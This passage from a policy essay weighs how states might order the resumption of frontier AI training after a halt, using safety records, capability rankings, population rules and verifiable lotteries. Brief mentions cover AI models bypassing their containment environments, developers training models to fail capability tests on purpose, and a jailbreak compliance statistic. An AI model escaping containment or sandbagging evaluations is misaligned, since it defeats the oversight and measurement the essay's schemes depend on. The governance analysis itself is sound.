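| Atypical BSE, which probably arises spontaneously | None | None if the country destroys the animal |
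| Home-grown animal born before the country brought the risk under control | No negligible status until 11 years after the animal's birth | None if the country destroys it |
| Home-grown animal born later | No negligible status until 11 years after the animal's birth | None if the country shows within 90 days that it has controlled the source and the risk is still negligible |

Importers can still punish a country that keeps its status. Ireland had to stop exporting beef to China for more than a year and a half after it found one atypical case, according to the Irish Farmers Journal. Brazil kept its negligible-risk status after its first recorded case, although the Scientific Commission noted "a considerable delay" before the country sent samples to a reference laboratory, Meat+Poultry reports.

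### Counting AI incidents

A simple count of AI incidents would repeat Canada's problem. The incidents of 2026 became known largely because American firms disclosed them or journalists investigated them. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google publish their failures while developers elsewhere keep quiet, the United States will have the longest list and so a later place in the order. A count cannot show whether that list is longer because American companies are less careful, because they run more systems and more powerful ones, or because they are more open.

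A short list of Chinese incidents does not prove concealment either. China's cyberspace regulator warned in September about models bypassing the controlled environments meant to contain them, so the authorities are clearly aware of the risk. But outsiders have no good way to tell whether a Chinese laboratory has had a similar incident. According to Triolo, both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Until then, differences in incident counts will mostly reflect how many incidents each country makes public.

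It can also be unclear which state's record an incident belongs on. In December 2003, American authorities found BSE in a cow in Washington State, and more than 50 countries banned American beef. The cow turned out to have been born in Alberta. If an American company's agent, running on rented chips in a third country, breaks into an Australian website, three states could each plausibly blame another. The simplest rule would count the incident against the state where the developer is based, since that state can regulate the developer. The state hosting the chips should share the blame if it ignored a warning.

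### Giving credit for disclosure

The parties can reduce the incentive to conceal incidents by penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Suppose a reported incident delays a state by six months, and outsiders discover one in five concealed incidents. Reporting then gives the shorter expected delay only if a state caught concealing an incident is delayed by more than 30 months. If promptly reported incidents bring no delay, even a small penalty for concealment makes reporting the better choice, at least for a state's place in the order.

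The parties could model their rule on WOAH's current one. A state would keep its place if it reported an incident at once and showed within 90 days that it had found and corrected the cause. Repeated failures with the same cause should still count against a state, as should severe harm, because a state whose laboratories caused a serious accident every few months would be dangerous however honestly it reported them. The parties should not give a bonus for each report, because that would encourage companies to report trivial faults in bulk.

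A company usually decides whether to disclose, but its whole country would wait longer if it did, so officials might also press the company to stay silent. Alberta paid the farmers directly, and the Canadian government still paid C$75 per sample after the province ended its own incentive in 2011, according to Alberta Agriculture and Rural Development's *Overview of the Canada and Alberta BSE Surveillance Program*. For AI, legal protection for companies and employees who report would probably matter more than money. States could also require both to report directly to an international body, so that no government could withhold a report.

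### How little a clean record proves

Using incident rates instead of counts corrects for some states training much more than others. One incident in 100 runs is a better record than one in 10. But rates can be misleading when a state has done only a few runs.

If runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of causing an incident, the probability of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 clean runs, the bound is about 10 percent, so a state with that record could still cause an incident in roughly one run in ten. Bringing the bound down to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs. The same formula fits the older BSE targets, under which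 large countries needed 300,000 points to detect one case in 100,000 cattle with 95 percent confidence.

If state A has had two incidents in 200 runs and state B none in ten, B has both the lower count and the lower rate. But the upper bound is about 3 percent for A and 26 percent for B, because far less is known about B. The parties could rank states by the upper bound, or rank only states with a minimum number of observed runs. Either would favour states with large AI industries, and a small state might never reach the minimum. It would be fairer to treat B's record as unknown, much as WOAH has a category for undetermined risk, and to place B by other criteria.

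A state could also meet a minimum number of runs by padding its record. With 1,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours and 300 of them in about a year. Near copies of one run would not be independent, so the 300th would add almost nothing to what the first had shown. Inspectors would have to decide which runs differ enough to count. Finke describes this problem more generally. Companies with money at stake will work to satisfy a condition for relaxing the limits whatever its purpose, and conditions that are easy to verify tend to measure risk less accurately.

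Even 300 varied runs under the cap would be weak evidence of how safely a state would train above it. A small model may cause no incidents because it isn't capable of breaking into anything, even if its developers are careless. Records from before the halt include larger models, but they would be years old by the time training resumes, and only a few states have them. The most important evidence, a record of training above the cap, can only come from states that have already resumed. If the parties raise the limits in steps, a safety record would therefore be more useful for deciding when a state may move from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP than for deciding which state goes first.

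## Ordering by capability level

States could also resume in an order based on how capable their best AI models are. If the leader, the state with the most capable models, resumes first, the states keep their ranking from before the halt. If the followers resume first, they can catch up while the leader waits. Verification readiness and a safety record help show whether others can trust a state to train. Capability mostly affects whether a state will agree to the halt at all, because either order favors one side at the other's expense.

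The choice matters most for the United States and China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, writes in its essay *2028* (2026) that China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing the frontier.

### How a six-month gap changes the lead

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the same average for 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI found that growth accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and the best score has since risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month.

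Assuming each country improves at this rate once it resumes, the United States would keep its seven-month lead if both resumed on the same day. If it resumed six months before China, its lead would grow to 13 months, or about 16 points, by the time China started. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and o1, which OpenAI released 21 months later. If China resumed six months before the United States, the American lead would shrink to one month, or about one point.

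If two rivals resume *g* months apart, a lead of *L* months becomes *L* + *g* if the leader goes first and *L* − *g* if the follower does. Each government can therefore work out in advance what it stands to lose by going second.

Newer estimates of the lead are slightly higher. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for a more recent pair of models, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese labs are losing access to chips.

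| American lead before the halt | Lead if the United States goes first | Lead if China goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (smallest since 2023) | 10 months, 12.5 points | China leads by 2 months, 2.5 points |
| 7 months (average) | 13 months, 16.3 points | 1 month, 1.3 points |
| 9 months (highest recent estimate) | 15 months, 18.8 points | 3 months, 3.8 points |
| 14 months (largest since 2023) | 20 months, 25 points | 8 months, 10 points |

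The points in the table are based on a rate of 15 a year. Epoch AI has since put the rate at 14 a year from September 2024 onwards, which would lower them all by about 7 percent. The uncertainty about the lead matters far more, because the size of the lead determines whether China would still be behind after going first.

These figures also assume that a state's progress returns to its old rate as soon as it resumes, but a low limit on training compute would prevent that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and, much less certainly, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP per run, American developers would have to use less compute per run than they did years earlier, though with better algorithms. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took only about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer could more than double the compute it used. A low limit would probably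 shrink the American lead whichever country resumed first.

A further assumption is that nothing leaks from one state to another. Developers can train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier partly by distilling American models, although several of the laboratories deny it, according to Tom's Hardware. A waiting state could distil the first state's new model in runs below the cap, and the lead would then grow by less than six months. The parties could forbid the first state to release its models until the next state resumes, but its companies would then lose much of the income from resuming early.

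A head start could also leave a rival further behind than the table shows. Anthropic argues that developers with more computation find better algorithms, and that frontier models increasingly help build their successors. If so, a state that trained alone for six months might progress faster than 1.25 points a month.

### Letting the leader go first

The leading state gives up the most by joining a halt, and letting it resume first would compensate it. A halt that the leader refused to join would achieve little. Starting with the leader is also the only order that would extend the technological lead Washington wants to keep.

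Some people would also prefer this order on political grounds. Anthropic argues in an essay that democracies must lead in AI because the political system in which developers build the most advanced models will shape the rules for using them. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such models for automated repression and military advantage. The essay recommends tighter export controls, measures against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, which Anthropic thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It proposes neither a halt nor an order of resumption, but letting the United States resume six months early would produce a lead of 13 months, so anyone who shares Anthropic's aim has a reason to favour an early US start.

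The essay also argues that a leader with more time could be more careful about safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that does not make it wrong. A more serious problem is that a lead over China would not reduce competition within the United States. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within about four points of one another on Epoch's index, so each would still have two close domestic rivals during the head start.

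Other states would have little reason to accept this order. China is about seven months behind the United States now and would end up 13 months behind under this agreement, so it would have to value the safety of a halt enough to accept a worse position. Anthropic describes a lead as a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, and Chinese negotiators would presumably see an American head start the same way.

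### Letting the follower go first

Letting China resume training early would ease Chinese suspicion that a halt exists to preserve American superiority. The United States would lose less by waiting than China would, since it would keep its existing models and its larger stock of chips. This order might therefore require less sacrifice than any other way of bringing the trailing state into an agreement.

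Letting the follower resume first also has a safety advantage. A state that starts seven months behind and trains for six months at the old rate ends up just short of the leader's level before the halt. Its runs would produce few new capabilities, while inspectors gained experience monitoring large runs. If the leader went first, its first large run could exceed every earlier model. This is a good reason to begin with the follower for states that want an order mainly as a precaution.

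The advantage depends on how much compute the follower is allowed. After several years of better algorithms, a single run of 10^25 FLOP might pass the old frontier, so the parties would have to account for that progress when they set the limit. A familiar level of capability can also be more dangerous when a less careful developer has it. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese laboratories often publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards altogether. The parties could require adequate safeguards before a state resumes training, but a follower that failed to meet the requirement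 would lose the early place that had persuaded it to sign.

The leader would be agreeing to give up nearly all of its lead. If the United States led by seven months and resumed six months after China, its lead would shrink to one month, creating the close race that Anthropic warns about. If it had led by four months, China would be ahead when the United States resumed. A three-month gap would preserve four months of a seven-month lead, but it might be too short to serve as a precaution. The two countries could also alternate in shorter turns, though they would have to negotiate a rotation.

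Resuming in reverse order of capability works badly with many parties. If 11 parties resumed this way, six months apart, China would wait four and a half years and the United States five, while states with no frontier developer would hold most of the early places. Letting less capable states go first only makes sense among states that could train frontier models.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

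The Washington Naval Treaty let some weaker states resume building first but kept them weaker. Its five parties agreed to stop building new capital ships, which were mainly battleships, for ten years from 12 November 1921. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (HM Stationery Office, 1924) sets a total capital-ship tonnage for each navy and lists when each could begin replacing its old ships.

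| Party | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Start of new construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100 percent | 1931, but it could finish two ships already under construction |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100 percent | 1931, except for two ships in 1922 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60 percent | 1931 |
| France | 175,000 | 33 percent | 1927 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33 percent | 1927 |

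France and Italy could each begin 35,000 tons of new ships in 1927 and another 35,000 in 1929. The treaty gives no reason for their early start, but their ships were smaller. France's largest was 23,500 metric tons, while Japan kept two of 33,800 tons and Britain kept the *Hood*, at 41,200. The larger navies could tolerate the early start because neither France nor Italy could ever exceed a third of the American tonnage. By 1942, when the treaty's tables end, the United States and Britain would each have had 15 new ships and Japan nine.

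An AI agreement could likewise set the order in which states resume separately from the limit on each state. China might resume first with a limit that kept it below the pre-halt American frontier, and the United States might resume later with a higher one. This could make an early Chinese start acceptable to the United States. The limits would be less reliable than in the naval case, however, because better algorithms can make AI systems more capable after a limit is set, whereas a battleship's displacement stays fixed. China would also have to accept a limit that was openly lower than its rival's.

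According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan accepted such a limit in 1922 because its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the Americans would have to reduce their fleet in return, making it less of a threat. The treaty's list of American ships for disposal includes 13 that were unfinished. A follower may therefore accept a lower rank if it expects a race to leave it even further behind.

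France was less content with the ratios. When it deposited its ratification in 1923, it declared that they did not reflect the relative importance of the parties' maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship. States assigned a place in the order for resuming AI training might want to make a similar declaration, so that a late place would not count against them in future negotiations over chips or military AI.

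The three largest navies never began the replacement programme that the earlier treaty had scheduled for them, because the parties to the London Naval Treaty of 1930 gave up their right to begin replacement ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy could still build the tonnage due in 1927 and 1929, which implies that they had not yet used all of it. Their early start had evidently been worth less to them than the treaty tables suggest. A state could likewise leave an early place in an AI order unused if it lacked the money or the chips.

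The London treaty also let a party delay building a replacement ship without losing the right to build it. An order of resumption should contain the same rule. Otherwise a state that was not ready might start a large training run just to keep its place, which would defeat the order's precautionary purpose.

By 1934, Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States. That December it gave the notice that ended the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, just as the London postponement ran out, so the three largest navies left the Washington limits on the same day instead of in the planned sequence. Japan had accepted a lower rank for a limited period but would not renew it. An order for resuming AI training that keeps a rival behind for several years runs the same risk, particularly if the rival can leave at short notice.

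### The 1967 cut-off

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, gives states a lasting status based on their capability at one date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, although China had tested its first device only in October 1964. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. Finke notes that India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed.

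The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a cutoff date that had already passed, so no government could rush to test a device in order to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. An AI agreement that let the state with the most capable models resume first would also need a cutoff in the past. If governments learned that the ranking would depend on their best models next January, each would have a reason to start its largest run before then, and the talks would cause the race that the halt was supposed to prevent.

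A ranking from a past date becomes outdated. Suppose the parties rank states by their models on the day the halt begins and lift the halt five years later. All the states will have trained under the same cap in the meantime, and those that were behind may have learned most of what the leader knew. The ranking could still be a neutral way to settle who goes first, but it would be poor evidence of the gap in capability when the halt ends. A new ranking at that point would be more accurate, but states would have time to prepare for it.

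The nuclear ranking also has no end date, whereas an order of resumption ends once the last state has resumed. A late place is therefore easier to accept than permanent exclusion, provided the order does finish. But if the advantage from a head start compounds, as Anthropic expects, the effects could last much longer than the order.

### Measuring capability and cheating on the measurement

Even tonnage needed a careful definition. The Washington treaty measured a ship complete with crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. AI has no comparable unit, and Finke notes that nobody has specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate manipulation.

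The choice of test can greatly change the apparent lead. In early October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3 percent behind their American rivals, the smallest gap yet, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It used LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Tom's Hardware later reported scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 47 points for the best Chinese model and 65 for Anthropic's. Newer American models account for part of the wider gap, but a change in Artificial Analysis's method also moved the Chinese models slightly further back.

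A single index leaves considerable uncertainty too. In Epoch AI's data for December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, with a plausible range from 148.8 to 157.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, with a range from 141.0 to 147.2. The ranges do not overlap, so GPT-5.2 was very probably the more capable model, but the difference could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 16.2 points.

Converting points into months is also difficult, because developers release models at irregular intervals. The commentator scaling01 describes three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 140 in January and one that scores 150 in September, and the follower reaches 145 in December. The follower is 11 months behind if measured from the leader's January model and three months behind if measured from the September model. A straight line between the leader's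 two models reaches 145 in May, which puts the follower seven months behind. scaling01 prefers fitting lines to the data, which seems the most reasonable method, but a government could defend any of the three.

The number of points per month isn't stable either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. That is two points a month, instead of the 1.25 used above.

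All of these measures put the United States ahead of China, so the parties could probably agree on who leads. They would find it much harder to agree on the size of the lead. If China went first, they would need to know that size to decide how long the United States should wait before resuming. An error of three months could mean that the United States resumed in second place.

Lower in the ranking, even the order could be unclear. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest score in the data to December 2025, at about 154. Britain would rank level with the United States and ahead of China if it could claim the model, but otherwise it might have no frontier model. The parties would have to decide whether a model belongs to the state where the researchers work, where the parent company is based or where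 the chips are.

No state has yet had the chance to cheat for a place in such an order, so any account of how states would do it is inference. If the most capable state went first, states would want to look more capable than they are. A developer could raise its model's score by training it on the test questions or by distilling a rival's model. Inspectors could counter the first method with new, secret questions. Distillation would be harder to counter, because the model would really have the abilities, even if its developer could not have produced them alone.

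If the follower resumed first, states would want to look less capable. The simplest way would be to withhold their best models from public release, since comparisons such as CAISI's cover only publicly released models. Anthropic restricted a model for other reasons in April 2026, when it released its Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A developer could also train a model to fail certain tests on purpose. Inspectors would have trouble proving this, because solving a new problem shows that a model has the ability, but failing could mean either that it lacks the ability or that its developer has suppressed it.

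Understating capability is also the more dangerous kind of cheating, because other states would learn late, or never, that a hazardous model existed. This counts against letting the follower go first unless the parties can rank states without relying on tests. They could rank them by declared chips, which inspectors would be counting anyway. A state that understated its stock would be breaking the halt itself and would risk discovery at every inspection. Chip counts measure what a state could train rather than what it has trained, but that potential may be more relevant to deciding who should have a head start.

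## Ordering by population or by lot

States could resume training in order of population or by drawing lots. Both rules avoid most of the disputes and manipulation that can arise when states are ranked by measures of readiness, safety or capability, because they ignore how a state has behaved and what its laboratories can do. For the same reason, they could let a reckless state go first.

### Equal people, unequal states

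The argument for population is that people matter equally wherever they live. If permission to train frontier models is valuable, a state with 1.4 billion people has a stronger claim to it than a state with 5 million, because it represents more people. The ranking is also easy to work out, since the UN publishes population estimates for every country and no government can raise its population much before a deadline. Only close cases would be difficult, such as India and China. India has about 1,460 million people and China about 1,410 million, a difference of 3.5 percent, and India completed its last census in 2011.

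Some ethicists have defended ignoring merit on principle. In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) argued that the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines should neither punish nor reward countries for their handling of the pandemic, partly because the people at risk often had little say in it. Citizens of a country with careless AI laboratories could also argue that they had little say in how those laboratories were run. But a frontier training run, unlike a vaccination, might endanger people in neighbouring countries, so other states have a reason to care about the conduct of whoever goes first.

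### What happened in COVAX

COVAX was a scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly and sharing them among countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) led it with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. By the end of 2020, 190 economies had signed up, according to Gavi (2023).

WHO (2020) planned to begin by giving each country enough vaccine doses for 3 percent of its population, roughly enough for health and care workers. Further instalments would follow until every country had enough for 20 percent. Ideally, all countries would receive one instalment before any received the next. Once every country had reached 20 percent, those at higher risk would receive doses faster, with risk judged by the spread of the virus and the strength of the health system.

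WHO's reasons for starting with population were largely practical. With a fixed percentage, governments and manufacturers knew what to expect, and WHO hoped this would encourage more countries to take part. It probably did. Manriquez Roa, Holzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 experts for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, who thought the 20 percent rule had helped persuade a variety of countries to join, including some that paid for their own doses.

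Emanuel and colleagues objected that two countries with equal populations can suffer very different numbers of early deaths. Nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population, they pointed out, instead of by the number of people with HIV. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, has three phases:

| Phase | Aim | Countries with priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent early deaths | Those where each dose would save the most years of life |
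| 2 | Reduce economic and social harm as well | Those where each dose would also do most to reduce poverty and protect national income |
| 3 | End the spread of the virus | Those with the highest transmission rates |

The model measures years of life lost against one standard life expectancy, so a death at 40 counts the same in Chad as in Japan. Emanuel and colleagues conceded that their measures, unlike population figures, needed estimates and judgement, but they thought that population does not measure what matters morally.

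COVAX had too few doses to test its population rule properly. It started without cash reserves, so it could not sign early contracts, and export bans then delayed its supplies. Large deliveries began only in the third quarter of 2021 (Gavi). That September, COVAX cut its forecast for the year from 2 billion doses to 1.425 billion (Medical Xpress, 2021). By 23 January 2022 it had shipped 1.03 billion doses, 61 percent of those it had allocated (Yoo, Mehta and colleagues, 2022, *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*).

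Actual deliveries were far from proportional. Covering 20 percent of a population with two doses each takes 0.4 doses per person. In Yoo and colleagues' data, Haiti had received 0.07 per person and Chad 0.08, while Bhutan had received 0.66 and Saint Lucia more than one. According to *COVID-19 Vaccines*, India, which would come first in an order by population, had received the least per person.

Under the rule, COVAX also sent doses to countries that did not need them. Guarascio (2021) reported for Reuters that some rich states were still eligible for their share after buying vaccines directly from manufacturers. By the middle of 2021, more than 60 percent of people in high-income countries had received a first dose, compared with less than 3 percent in low-income countries, according to *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* (Voit, Timmermann and colleagues, 2023). In October 2021, COVAX for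 the first time supplied only the countries with the lowest coverage. When it closed at the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, and two-dose coverage had reached 57 percent in the 92 lower-income economies it subsidised, compared with 67 percent worldwide.

The willingness of 190 economies to join COVAX is weak evidence that states would accept ordering AI training by population. Rich countries gave up very little by joining, because they could still buy vaccines elsewhere. By December 2021, the expert group that checked COVAX's allocations had approved only 730 million of the roughly 8 billion doses given worldwide, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*. Under a halt, a state with a late place could not train above the cap anywhere, so it would have much more reason to fight the rule.

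### A place without chips

A populous state may be unable to use an early place. Nigeria, Bangladesh and India each have more than 150 million people but no developer near the frontier, although India has large data centres. To stop states from selling early places, the parties might also require that the turn of the developer's home state has come. American companies then could not train in India until the United States' turn came.

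The vaccine planners faced a similar problem. Emanuel and colleagues thought that sending doses to a country unable to administer them would waste a lifesaving resource, though fairness might require helping it build the capacity. WHO planned to pass over a country that was not ready and let it catch up at a faster pace later. Catching up would be riskier with AI, because a state that had missed three turns could carry out four runs in quick succession, and the other states would lose the time they were meant to have to learn from each run before the next. A state should therefore be able to postpone a turn, but not to save up several.

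Even if a populous country had the chips, its people might want something else more than the right to train. Unlike a vaccine dose, which benefits the person who receives it, permission to train benefits a developer first, and other people only if they can use the model. A nurse in Lagos gains more from cheap access to a good medical model trained in California than from a poor one trained in Nigeria. The principle that people matter equally is therefore a better argument for sharing the benefits of AI, through low prices or a share of the income, than for ordering training by population.

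Governments of populous states could reply that promises to share are unreliable. By October 2021, high-income countries had pledged 945 million vaccine doses but had delivered 13 percent of them to COVAX, according to Voit and colleagues. A government that remembers this may want its own right to train as insurance. One solution would be to let an early state begin its next run only after it has provided the access it promised after the last one.

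### Turns by the D'Hondt method

Listing states by population gives each of them one place. To give larger states more turns, the states could use the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to share out parliamentary seats. They would divide each state's population by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the state with the highest remaining quotient would get the next turn. The table shows the quotients in millions for four states, with the first ten turns in brackets.

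| Party | Divided by 1 | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 (1st) | 730 (3rd) | 487 (5th) | 365 (8th) |
| China | 1,410 (2nd) | 705 (4th) | 470 (6th) | 353 (9th) |
| European Union | 450 (7th) | 225 | 150 | 113 |
| United States | 347 (10th) | 174 | 116 | 87 |

The turns therefore go to India, China, India, China, India, China, the EU, India, China and the United States. This is close to proportional, since India has 40 percent of the four parties' combined population and gets four turns in ten. But with six months between turns, the United States would wait four and a half years for its first turn and nine and a half for its second. China would start four years earlier. If both countries progressed at their old rate after their first turn, China would go from seven months behind the United States to more than three years ahead.

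No American government is likely to sign such an agreement. Adding more parties would make the order worse for the United States. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil each have more than 200 million people, so all four would get a first turn before the United States got its second.

Political parties in Northern Ireland use the D'Hondt method to take turns choosing ministries under the Northern Ireland Act 1998. The largest party picks first, and each later pick goes to the party with the highest quotient, which is its number of seats divided by one more than the number of ministries it already holds. Former enemies have accepted this partly because the picks follow one another quickly, so a party that picks late gets a less attractive ministry but can start governing at the same time as the others. A state placed late in an order of resumption would instead wait years before it could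 resume training.

The parties could soften the rule by dividing each population by 1, 3, 5 and so on, as the Sainte-Laguë method does. The United States would then move up from tenth to sixth and wait two and a half years. Using the square root of each population with the D'Hondt method would also put it sixth. China would still go second under either option.

The D'Hondt method also favours blocs. The EU gets the seventh turn as a single party. If its members took part separately, Germany, with about 84 million people, would get the 38th, more than 18 years after the first. Other regions would therefore have a reason to form blocs, even if their members did not intend to regulate AI together.

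The parties could instead set compute allowances by population and let every state resume on the same day, which would be closer to what COVAX did. If the four parties shared a total of 10^26 FLOP, India would get about 4 × 10^25 and the United States about 9.5 × 10^24, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. No state would have to wait, but the United States would hardly find this more acceptable.

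### When a lottery is fair

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known defence of lotteries in *Fairness* (1990). He distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person a good. He argues that fairness requires people to receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claims. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, it cannot usefully be divided, so one claim will go unmet. A lottery cannot remove this unfairness, but it gives each person an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good.

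All states could resume training on the same day, so permission to train is divisible. Broome's argument therefore applies only after the parties have decided, for example as a precaution, that one state must go before the others, because first place is indivisible.

A lottery is also attractive for two rivals because, on average, neither gains at the other's expense. If the United States and China tossed a coin to decide which would resume six months before the other, the seven-month American lead would become either 13 months or one month, which averages to seven. Choosing either the leader or the follower to go first would favor one country over the other.

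The stakes are much higher with more parties. If 11 parties drew lots for places six months apart, the United States and China would on average be four places, or two years, apart. Two years is about 30 points on Epoch AI's index, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A government may reasonably refuse that gamble even if the odds are fair.

The main objection to an equal lottery is that states' claims are not equal. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would have the same chance of going first as the United States. Some states also present much greater risks than others. Limiting the lottery to states that had passed a gate would exclude the most dangerous ones but would not make the remaining states' claims equal.

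Broome's theory offers a partial answer on risk. In his example, a group has to send someone on a mission that will probably be fatal, and one member would do the job better than the rest. Her talent is a good reason to send her, but it does not weaken her claim to be spared, so sending her without a lottery is unfair to her even if it is the right decision. Similarly, a state's skill at training safely is a reason to let it go first, but does not give it a stronger claim to the benefits. The other states, which have an equal claim to those benefits, could accept the loss and ask for compensation.

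### Lots in international practice

States already use lots to settle some questions between them. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, its president draws lots if an election for a single post remains tied. In 1981, the candidates from Iraq and Bangladesh each received 73 votes for the Assembly presidency. The outgoing president drew lots, and Iraq's Ismat Kittani won.

New bodies have also used lots to decide how long their first members serve, so that their terms do not all end together. The Rome Statute required this for the first 18 judges of the International Criminal Court, elected in 2003. Six served three years, six served six years and six served the full nine. When the UN set up its Human Rights Council in 2006, the first 47 member states drew lots for terms of one, two or three years.

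In all these cases, the people or states in the draw had already won enough votes to be acceptable, and the losers gave up at most a few years in office. As far as is known, states have not drawn lots for anything comparable to a head start in a military technology. They sometimes avoid a draw even when the stakes are modest, as in 2016, when Italy and the Netherlands tied at 95 votes each for a Security Council seat and agreed to serve one year each.

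A draw for the order of resumption needs to make every sequence equally likely. The UN General Assembly's method for roll-call votes would therefore be a bad model, because the Assembly's president draws only the first country and the rest follow in English alphabetical order. If China, the European Union, India and the United States used this method, the United States would go ahead of China in three of the four possible draws, all except the one in which China was drawn first.

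### A draw that distrustful states can check

The United States and China would not trust each other to conduct a draw, and might not trust a third party either. Cryptographers have solved much of this problem. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), Manuel Blum showed how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin at a distance. A version for several states works as follows.

1. Four parties can resume in 24 different sequences. The parties publish a list of these, numbered from 0 to 23.
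2. Each party secretly chooses a number from 0 to 23 and commits to it by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint. The fingerprint does not disclose the number, but the party cannot later change the number without producing a different fingerprint.
3. Once all the fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their numbers, and everyone checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The parties add up the numbers and divide by 24. The remainder picks the sequence.

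Suppose China chose 17, the EU 5, India 22 and the United States 9. The sum is 53, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 24. If the 24 possible orders are listed alphabetically, with China, the EU, India, the United States as number 0, then number 5 is China, the United States, India, the EU.

A party that chooses its own number at random does not have to trust the others' choices. Whatever the other three numbers add up to, each of the 24 numbers the party could choose leads to a different sequence, so all sequences are equally likely. Even if the other three parties conspire, they cannot influence the result as long as they commit to their numbers without knowing this party's number.

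With only 24 possible numbers, a rival could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matched, so every party has to add a long string of random characters to its number before making the fingerprint. A party could also copy another's fingerprint, wait for the other to reveal its number, and then reveal the same one. Including the party's name in the fingerprint prevents this.

The remaining weakness is that somebody has to reveal last, and once the other three have revealed, that party can work out the result before anyone else. If it dislikes the result, it can refuse to reveal and blame a technical fault. If the others then repeat the draw, a party willing to do this once could raise its chance of first place from 25 to 44 percent. A party that only wanted to avoid coming last could reduce that risk from 25 to 6 percent.

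The simplest remedy is to move any party that fails to reveal to last place and draw again among the others. But a party that has already drawn last place then loses nothing by staying silent, and it could do so in the hope that a new draw would put its rival lower. Any party that fails to reveal should therefore also have to wait longer, perhaps by one extra gap.

A second remedy is to let other states recover a number that a party withholds. When each party commits to its number, it could also split the number into pieces and give one piece to each of, for example, ten other states, using a method that lets any seven of them reconstruct it. The draw could then go ahead without the silent party. However, seven of those states acting together could also read the number early.

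The parties could also delay the result by feeding the sum into a calculation that takes about a week even on the fastest computers, and requiring everyone to reveal within an hour. The last party would then have to decide whether to reveal before it knew the outcome. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) describes such calculations, which are slow to perform but quick to check. The parties would need a wide safety margin, since the states most likely to have secretly faster chips are the ones with the most at stake.

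When only two states take part, they need some outside help of this kind, because Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties who only exchange messages can't completely remove the advantage of being able to quit. The United States and China would need a penalty, a delay or a source of chance that neither controls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, uses public events such as lottery results to choose a committee from a list of volunteers. It publishes the list and the formula beforehand so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

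### The 1969 draft lottery

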